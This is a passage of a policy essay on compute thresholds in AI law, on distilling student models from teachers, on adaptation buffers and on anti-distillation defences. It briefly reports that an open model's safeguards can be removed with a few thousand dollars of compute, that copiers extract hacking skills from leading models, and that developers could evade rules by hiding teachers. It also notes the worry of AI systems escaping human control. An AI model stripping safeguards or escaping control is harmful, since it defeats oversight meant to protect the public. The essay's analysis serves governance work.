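| Training the teacher's base model | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| The teacher's reinforcement learning | 6.6 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^24 |

The final total is more than 30,000 times the first but still less than half the EU threshold. The number of discarded samples is the least certain assumption, but it barely affects the result. Chips running at full speed, roughly 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 2 × 10^22 operations in the 5,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek reported for producing the samples.

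The total depends much more on which of R1's parameters are counted. Counting all 671 billion, instead of the 37 billion used for each token, would put training the base model alone at 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the parameters in use, since the others add no operations.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, DeepSeek might not count as the provider of this student. The base model came from Alibaba's Qwen team, and the Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company modifying someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of the base model's training compute is 5.5 × 10^22 operations. Fine-tuning the student and generating its samples took about 3.3 × 10^21, roughly a seventeenth of that. But the one-third rule is only an indicator of whether a model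 has changed significantly, and this one clearly had, judging by how much better the student did on the AIME than its base model.

When a small model makes its own discoveries, the compute used to make them counts towards its total. Erben and colleagues illustrate their rules with AlphaGo Zero, although it is not a general-purpose model. For each move in its practice games, the program used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search and about 10^11 to train on the result. They would count both, because the search produced training material suited to the network at that moment. If a second network had learned from the finished program, none of that search would have counted towards the second network's total.

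### A teacher above every threshold

R1 is too small to show what happens when the law covers the teacher. Suppose a large American company trains a teacher on 83 trillion tokens, using 1 trillion parameters per token, which takes 5 × 10^26 operations. It then trains a new network with 10 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens, which takes 10^24 operations.

The company could teach this student in two ways. The teacher could write 100 billion tokens of private training text, which would take another 2 × 10^23 operations. Or it could supply its probabilities for every token the student trains on, which would take 3.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than the student's own training.

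| Rule | Is the student covered if it learns from text? | And if it learns from probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | No (1.2 × 10^24) | Probably (3.4 × 10^25) |
| 2023 executive order, now revoked | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| RAISE Act, 2025 bill | Yes, if its capabilities are similar to the teacher's | Yes, if its capabilities are similar to the teacher's |
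| RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Probably not (cost below $5 million) | Only if the teacher's work counts towards the cost |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No |

Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. At that rate, the student's own training would cost about $700,000. Even if New York had kept the clause, the $5 million minimum in the signed version of the RAISE Act would have exempted many cheaply trained students.

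The result for the EU also depends on when the teacher produces its probabilities. If the company reused probabilities saved during the teacher's training, as Meta did with Behemoth, the computation that produced them would count as part of that training, which the guidelines exclude. The student's total would fall from 3.4 × 10^25 to about 10^24, even though the student would be no less capable.

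The teacher passes the threshold in all of these laws, but Pistillo and Villalobos warn that a developer could keep such a teacher "incognito" by never releasing it, and sell only the student. New York's amended act partly prevents this. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, whether or not it releases one. Every three months, a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the student, and it only has to report incidents that involve frontier models.

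In the EU, the duties apply to models that a company has placed on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, this includes models used internally for processes essential to providing a product. Training the student might be such a process, but the Commission does not give this example.

### Counting the whole project

Casper and colleagues propose that a developer should count all the computation it uses on a project, including for preparing data, training a teacher model and training versions it later abandons. The one exemption would be for work that solely reduces risks to society. They argue that any narrower rule would encourage developers to move computation into whichever activities don't count.

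They contrast this with guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include major AI companies. They say the Forum recommends counting only end-to-end training and leaving out abandoned versions and repeated calculations. A separately trained teacher would probably not count under that approach. This approach is easier to apply because a developer's records show what went into the final training run, while it can be hard to tell which experiments belonged to which project. In the example, the student's total is about 10^24 without the teacher's compute and more than 5 × 10^26 with it.

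Casper and colleagues exempt from the compute count any resources that a developer gets for free from someone else, such as an open model or dataset. It is often impossible to find out how much computation went into these, and anyone can already use the capabilities they provide. A regulator could still require a developer to count a resource that the developer itself released recently, for example within six months before the new project began. This exception is meant to stop a company from releasing a half-finished model and then treating it as free.

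Under these rules, DeepSeek would have to count R1's training compute towards its 1.5-billion-parameter student but could leave out that of Alibaba's base model, for a total of about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If another company had downloaded R1 and made the same student, it would count only the compute for generating the samples and fine-tuning, about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The first total is about 1,200 times the second, even though the models are identical. Counting this way makes sense for identifying developers with large resources, but not for estimating what a model can do.

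A company could also use the six-month limit to get around the rule by releasing a teacher openly, waiting seven months and then training the student. It would lose exclusive use of the teacher, which might be enough to deter it, and it would still have duties for the teacher if that model were covered.

### One teacher, many students

A total for the whole project can count the same computation more than once. Casper and colleagues criticise DeepSeek for reporting that V3 cost less than $6 million without including the cost of R1, which helped to teach it. The released R1 was built on V3's base model. If the version that taught V3 was too, adding R1's full total to V3's would count the base model's training twice. A rule could prevent this by counting each training run only once in any model's total.

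Deciding how to count compute is harder when one teacher has several students. R1 had six, so if each student's total includes all of R1's training, the same 4 × 10^24 operations are counted six times, for a combined 24 × 10^24. This doesn't matter when a regulator looks at one model at a time, since each student did benefit from all of the teacher's training. But the rule would also cover trivial models. If the company with the 5 × 10^26 teacher also used it to train a tiny spelling corrector, the corrector would be above every threshold.

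Dividing the teacher's computation among its students would be worse, because a company could exempt all of its students by making more of them. With six students, each would get a share of 8.3 × 10^25, below the American threshold of 10^26.

Casper and colleagues mention that legislators could regulate developers or families of models instead of individual models, but don't work out how. New York's original clause handled the spelling corrector by requiring the student model to have capabilities similar to its teacher's. But a regulator would have to test the student to check this, and one reason for using compute was to identify models before they can be tested.

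Pistillo and Villalobos avoid adding up the teacher's computation. One of their proposals would cover any student whose teacher is above the threshold. This rule can't count any computation twice, but it too would cover the spelling corrector. It would not cover R1's student, because R1 is below 10^25.

They also propose lowering the threshold about tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. The EU rule would then cover the student in the example, at 1.2 × 10^24, but the US rule would not if the student learned from text. R1's student, at 1.7 × 10^23, would still be exempt from both.

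The factor of ten has weak support. Some comes from reinforcement learning experiments in which agents with a teacher learned about ten times faster. Some comes from students with roughly a tenth of their teachers' parameters, which doesn't show that the students matched their teachers using a tenth of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also show a comparison of distilled and ordinary language models in which the saving was 60%, or a factor of 2.5. Busbridge and colleagues found that the saving shrinks as the student's own training grows, so no single factor would be right for every model.

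### When the teacher belongs to someone else

Companies that train on the output of a competitor's model are the hardest to cover. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's amended act does not treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses other companies' models. A company that trains its own student model on their output does more than use them, but only its own computation counts. If training the student took 10^24 operations, the company would have no duties under the act.

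Casper and colleagues would count the computation a developer buys, including through queries to another company's model. The developer would estimate this computation from public information and market prices, since the seller rarely discloses it. But this seems to add only the small amount of computation used to answer the queries. MiniMax and Moonshot may have collected up to 400 billion tokens from Claude. If Claude used 200 billion parameters per token, which is only a guess, generating those tokens took 1.6 × 10^23 operations, less than 2% of the EU threshold.

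They also propose a separate spending threshold, because a company's payments are easier to audit than another company's computation. But at the prices Erdil gives, those tokens would have cost at most about $6 million, much less than the $100 million in New York's original definition of a frontier model.

A rule that covers every student of an above-threshold teacher would not need this estimate. The regulator could publish a list of qualifying teachers, but it would need proof that a student had learned from one of them. A company that broke a provider's terms of use by training on its model's outputs has good reason to deny it, and the provider may be the only one with records. The rule would also have to define how much learning is enough. Web pages now contain many answers written by AI, so if any amount of a listed teacher's text were enough, almost every new model trained on the web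 would qualify as a student.

The lower threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos propose for distilled models requires even less information, since the regulator only has to know that a model had a teacher, not which one. If Karpathy is right that almost every small model in use has learned from a larger one, the proposal would in effect lower the threshold for nearly all of them.

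## What the split means for oversight based on compute

A regulator can use a compute threshold to catch the first model with a dangerous capability, or to track every later model that has it. Whether discovery requires a large model matters mainly for catching the first one.

If a discovery always takes a very large training run, each new capability first appears in a model that the law already covers. The developer has to assess the model's risks before anyone else has a similar one, which gives the government time to prepare. But the government has little control over what follows, because a new model trained on the large model's answers can stay far below the compute thresholds in both Europe and the United States.

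If small systems can make discoveries unaided, a compute threshold may miss a capability's first appearance too. Whether it does depends on how much computation the discovery takes, not on the number of parameters. AlphaGo Zero was a small network, but it played millions of practice games, which made its training one of the largest runs of its time, so a threshold set for 2017 could well have caught it. Specialised models are harder to catch. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that DeepMind's protein predictor AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations to train, and that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. A threshold on training compute also doesn't count search done after training. Poetiq's search program improved Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 without adding to any model's training compute.

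### Why the biggest spenders usually come first

Pilz and colleagues still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in general-purpose models from the companies that spend the most on compute. Their argument starts from a simple relationship:

p = f(i)

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute and p is the resulting model's performance. The function f depends on how many operations a dollar buys and how much performance those operations yield. Both improve over time, so the same money buys better performance every year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Reaching a given level of performance also takes less money every year, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

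Suppose a capability would cost $300 million to train at today's efficiency, and efficiency triples every year. A developer that spends $100 million on each model reaches the capability after one year. One that spends $10 million reaches it after about three years, and one that spends $10,000 after a little over nine. When the $10 million developer reaches it, the leader is spending ten times what the capability then costs, and has probably moved on to something new.

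This doesn't prove that the biggest spenders come first, because the basic model assumes that performance depends on spending and that everyone has equally good methods. A small company with a much better algorithm could overtake a larger company. Pilz and colleagues reply that real leaders have further advantages, since they attract top researchers, keep their methods secret and have raised their spending much faster than others.

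Distillation can shorten the followers' wait. In the example, the $10 million developer gets the capability about two years after the leader, but it might wait only months if it can learn from the leader's model. If the leader releases the model's weights, even the $10,000 developer can have the capability the same day.

The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement has little value. Some dangerous skills may be similar. Once a model can guide someone through every step of an attack, a stronger model may add little, which would let everyone else catch up. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the biggest spenders helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

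### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes between policies for the most advanced models and policies for a fixed level of capability. Governments can keep track of the most advanced models because training them takes huge numbers of chips. Restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, gets harder every year as the cost of reproducing it falls. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

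Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch the large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a similar comparison, noting that real nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

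Defenders can use the buffer only once they know about the capability. Suppose a model acquires a new hacking skill in January. Its developer notices in March and tells the government in April, and a model that anyone can download acquires the same skill in June. The buffer lasts five months, but defenders can use only two. A law that made the developer test the model in January and report immediately would give them up to three more months, even if the downloadable model still acquired the skill in June. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after many people have access to the model.

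One recent buffer also lasted about five months. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that Zhipu copied the hacking skills of leading American models. The committee wants restrictions on Chinese models, and the comparison comes from a competitor, but the US standards agency NIST also identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. The committee adds that a few thousand dollars' worth of compute is enough to remove the model's safeguards.

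Toner lists defences that governments could prepare, without estimating how long each would take. The table sorts some of them, along with a few others, by a rough guess at the time required:

| Length of buffer | Against hacking | Against biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A few weeks | Install existing fixes and disconnect exposed systems | Warn laboratories and companies that make DNA to order |
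| About six months | Use the new model to find and fix flaws in common software | Stockpile protective equipment and tighten the screening of DNA orders |
| Two or three years | Help power and water companies rework their security | Expand disease monitoring and vaccine production |
| Five years or more | Replace old industrial equipment | Develop a universal flu vaccine |

With a five-month buffer, a government that waits for the capability to appear has time only for the items in the first two rows. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is for developers and researchers to forecast capabilities before they arrive, so that the government could start earlier. The other is to delay wide availability a little, for example by keeping the most advanced models private for some months.

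British agencies used the buffer on 1 December 2026. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two models had solved its hardest hacking exercise. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day by advising organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Defenders thus got a warning from tests of the most advanced models that they could not have got from tests of small ones.

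Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Poetiq's result suggests that this could happen, because a better search program improved a finished model. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people, and doubts that adaptation would work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

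### The dispute over thresholds

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds in 2024 as the first stage of a two-stage system. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the government would impose restrictions only if the tests found any such capabilities. If one generation of models proved harmless, the government could raise the threshold for the next. Only a handful of large companies would have to run expensive tests.

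Dean Ball, a policy writer, made the opposite case the same year in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Ball argued that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, including start-ups. But if the government raises the threshold to spare them, it misses smaller models that can do what the large ones did earlier. For example, 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks. Ball accepted thresholds as a temporary way to get a few leading companies to talk to the government, but not as a basis for lasting regulation.

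The two sides are partly talking about different problems. Transformer defends thresholds as a way to catch new capabilities, and explicitly sets aside the question of what to do when those capabilities reach smaller models. Ball's example of GPT-4 concerns those smaller models, so it doesn't refute the defence of thresholds.

Ball thought that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, probably fell below the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. If so, a threshold designed for the next generation of models would have missed an important new capability when it first appeared. Transformer suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, and perhaps for answering, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. California's current law counts reinforcement learning, but no training total includes the compute later used to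 answer users.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at the company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold to work. She recommended thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers who described the separate uses of compute in distillation take a middle position and would keep thresholds but supplement them.

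Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how much work fixed and moving thresholds would create. The forecasts are medians, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Threshold | Public models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 (45–148) |

If the threshold were instead one-tenth of the largest training run so far, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That would be manageable for a regulator and would spare most start-ups, so it would answer half of Ball's objection. But as the largest training runs grew, the threshold would rise further above the small models that acquire old capabilities.

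A compute threshold would have to fall over time to keep covering a capability as it spreads. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and the computation required falls to a third every year. The threshold would have to drop to about 10^25 after two years and 10^24 after four, and more and more developers would exceed it with harmless models. A model distilled from the original might need only 10^24 operations in the first year. A single threshold can't both give early warning of new capabilities and track their spread for long, and the case for a moving threshold is strongest if its only purpose is early warning.

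### Duties for companies, or tests for every model

A law can place duties on companies instead of on individual models. Laws in California and New York partly do this, since their heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. But both still use training compute to decide who counts as a frontier developer, so the revenue test can only narrow that group.

A law could go further and cover everything a leading developer builds, including small models. This would make sense if leading companies make most discoveries but sometimes use small systems to do so, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. It would also cover a company's own distilled models without having to divide the teacher's compute among them.

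The main objection to basing duties on a company's income is that income is a poor guide to what its models can do. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, which a start-up could raise from investors before it earns anything. Distillation weakens the link further, because a company with very little money can train a capable student model. Duties for rich companies would help catch the first appearance of a capability but would do little about later copies.

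Testing every model for dangerous capabilities, whatever its size, would work whether or not discovering them takes a large model. It would catch a small model that discovered a dangerous capability itself as well as one that learned it from another model. Transformer objects that this would require thousands of expensive evaluations of models that nobody expects to be dangerous, and that start-ups could not afford them.

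A quick preliminary test could reduce the number of models that need a full evaluation. Suppose developers release 2,000 models in a year and five are dangerous. If the test catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 24 models need a full evaluation instead of 2,000. But the test misses one dangerous model, which may be all attackers need if its weights are public.

Passing a test also doesn't make a model permanently safe. Users can later remove its safeguards, train it further or add a search program. Testers would have to try the most effective of these methods themselves and repeat the tests when better methods appeared. If the model's weights were public, a bad result after release would come too late, since nobody can recall the copies.

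### Keeping copiers away from the teacher

If small models depend on large ones for new skills, a company can slow the spread of those skills by limiting what customers see. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that new defences had cut the data that copiers collected from its Claude models by about 90 to 99%. The defences mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article on these measures, describes a test of how much that reasoning helps a copier. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%.

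Hiding the full reasoning made a difference of almost nine points, but the student trained on summaries still did well. We can't tell how much it learned from the summaries without knowing its score before this training.

Even if the limits cut the number of tokens a company can collect by 99%, the rest may be enough to copy a skill. One percent of the 400 billion tokens that MiniMax and Moonshot may have collected from Claude is about as much as DeepSeek used to train the six models it distilled from R1. The limits probably hinder a company that wants to copy many skills more than they hinder a company that wants a particular skill and knows what to ask.

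Copiers can also buy conversations that other customers have had with a model, which is much harder to stop (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). They can switch to a company with weaker defences, as Anthropic warns, or to an open-weight teacher, which has no access limits. 许 reports that the defences have cost Anthropic meaningful revenue, because copiers pay for their queries, so its competitors have a financial reason not to adopt similar ones.

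Members of the US Congress have proposed several measures to make copying riskier. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April 2026, would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that a draft would have the government consider sanctions and additions to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the act, arguing in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that it would buy time to develop American models safely. A separate bipartisan bill would have NIST write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

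The Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 would bar the Defense Department from using listed Chinese models and any model substantially derived from them, including by distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes this provision and reports that, as of October, the government had not blacklisted any developer over distillation. The ban would protect the department from hidden faults in those models, but it wouldn't stop anyone else from training or using them.

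Punishing copiers is difficult because distillation is also an ordinary training method, as Anthropic acknowledges. China's commerce ministry calls it a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatens countermeasures if the United States uses it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The approach also assumes that small models need a teacher. If a developer could get the same skill from reinforcement learning, as Mistral nearly did, losing the teacher would raise the cost and perhaps add a few months.

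### Preparing for capabilities that have already spread

Attackers are already using AI that no training threshold can take away from them. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. It said attackers combine widely available hacking programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers give attackers access to models whose developers have not released the weights.

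The NCSC's report shows that capable models become cheap enough for criminals to use. But the NCSC does not say how large these open models are or what they learned from, so the report does not show whether a larger model was needed to discover their abilities.

The report is fairly encouraging for defenders. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, their hacking programs are easy to detect for now, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. This supports the approach in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which urges governments to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, as well as trying to control its spread. Such preparation is useful whether the capability came from a large model, a student model or a small system that found it alone.

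The report also shows the main difficulty, which is that a longer buffer helps only organisations that use it. If attackers succeed by exploiting old weaknesses, their victims had years to fix them and did not. Governments may therefore need to provide money and staff or set deadlines as well as issue warnings. Some attacks would remain even then. Pilz and colleagues note that a very good protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. They recommend that governments develop ways to restrict the spread of such capabilities before it begins.

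Defenders with the most advanced models may have an advantage over hackers, since they can look for flaws before weaker models find them. But Martin reports that the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

### One copy or a million

One copy of a small model needs little hardware, but running many copies takes a great deal. A model with 30 billion parameters that writes 50 tokens a second performs about 3 × 10^12 operations a second, which a gaming graphics card can handle. A million copies perform 3 × 10^18. That would take about 10,000 data-centre chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second at full speed and about 30% of that in practice. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used to calculate its own training costs, the chips would cost $480,000 a day. In a year, the copies would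 perform about 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold for training a frontier model.

Control over large amounts of compute therefore remains valuable after a capability has spread. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large companies could defend against misuse by running more or faster copies of their models than attackers can, even when the attackers' models are equally good. They also suggest that governments monitor large-scale use as well as large training runs.

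The philosopher Toby Ord made a related argument in 2025 about models that reason at length. If a capability takes a lot of computation for every answer, people who obtain the weights must still pay for that computation, so releasing or stealing a model matters less. A developer could discover a capability that few others could afford to use at first. This protection would weaken quickly if running costs kept falling 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found for fixed benchmark scores. At that rate, running the million copies would cost about $37,000 a day after one year.

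How much this helps depends on the kind of harm. Defrauding millions of people at once takes many copies of a model, but finding one flaw in a bank's software may take only a few. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that a single attacker used an open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days.

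Large-scale use may also be easier to hide than training. SB 1047 would have required data centres to check the identity of customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. Ball pointed out that a customer could avoid such a check by splitting the work among several data centres. Splitting a training run is hard because the chips have to exchange updates constantly. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so a customer could spread a million of them across hundreds of providers, and each provider would see only a few thousand.
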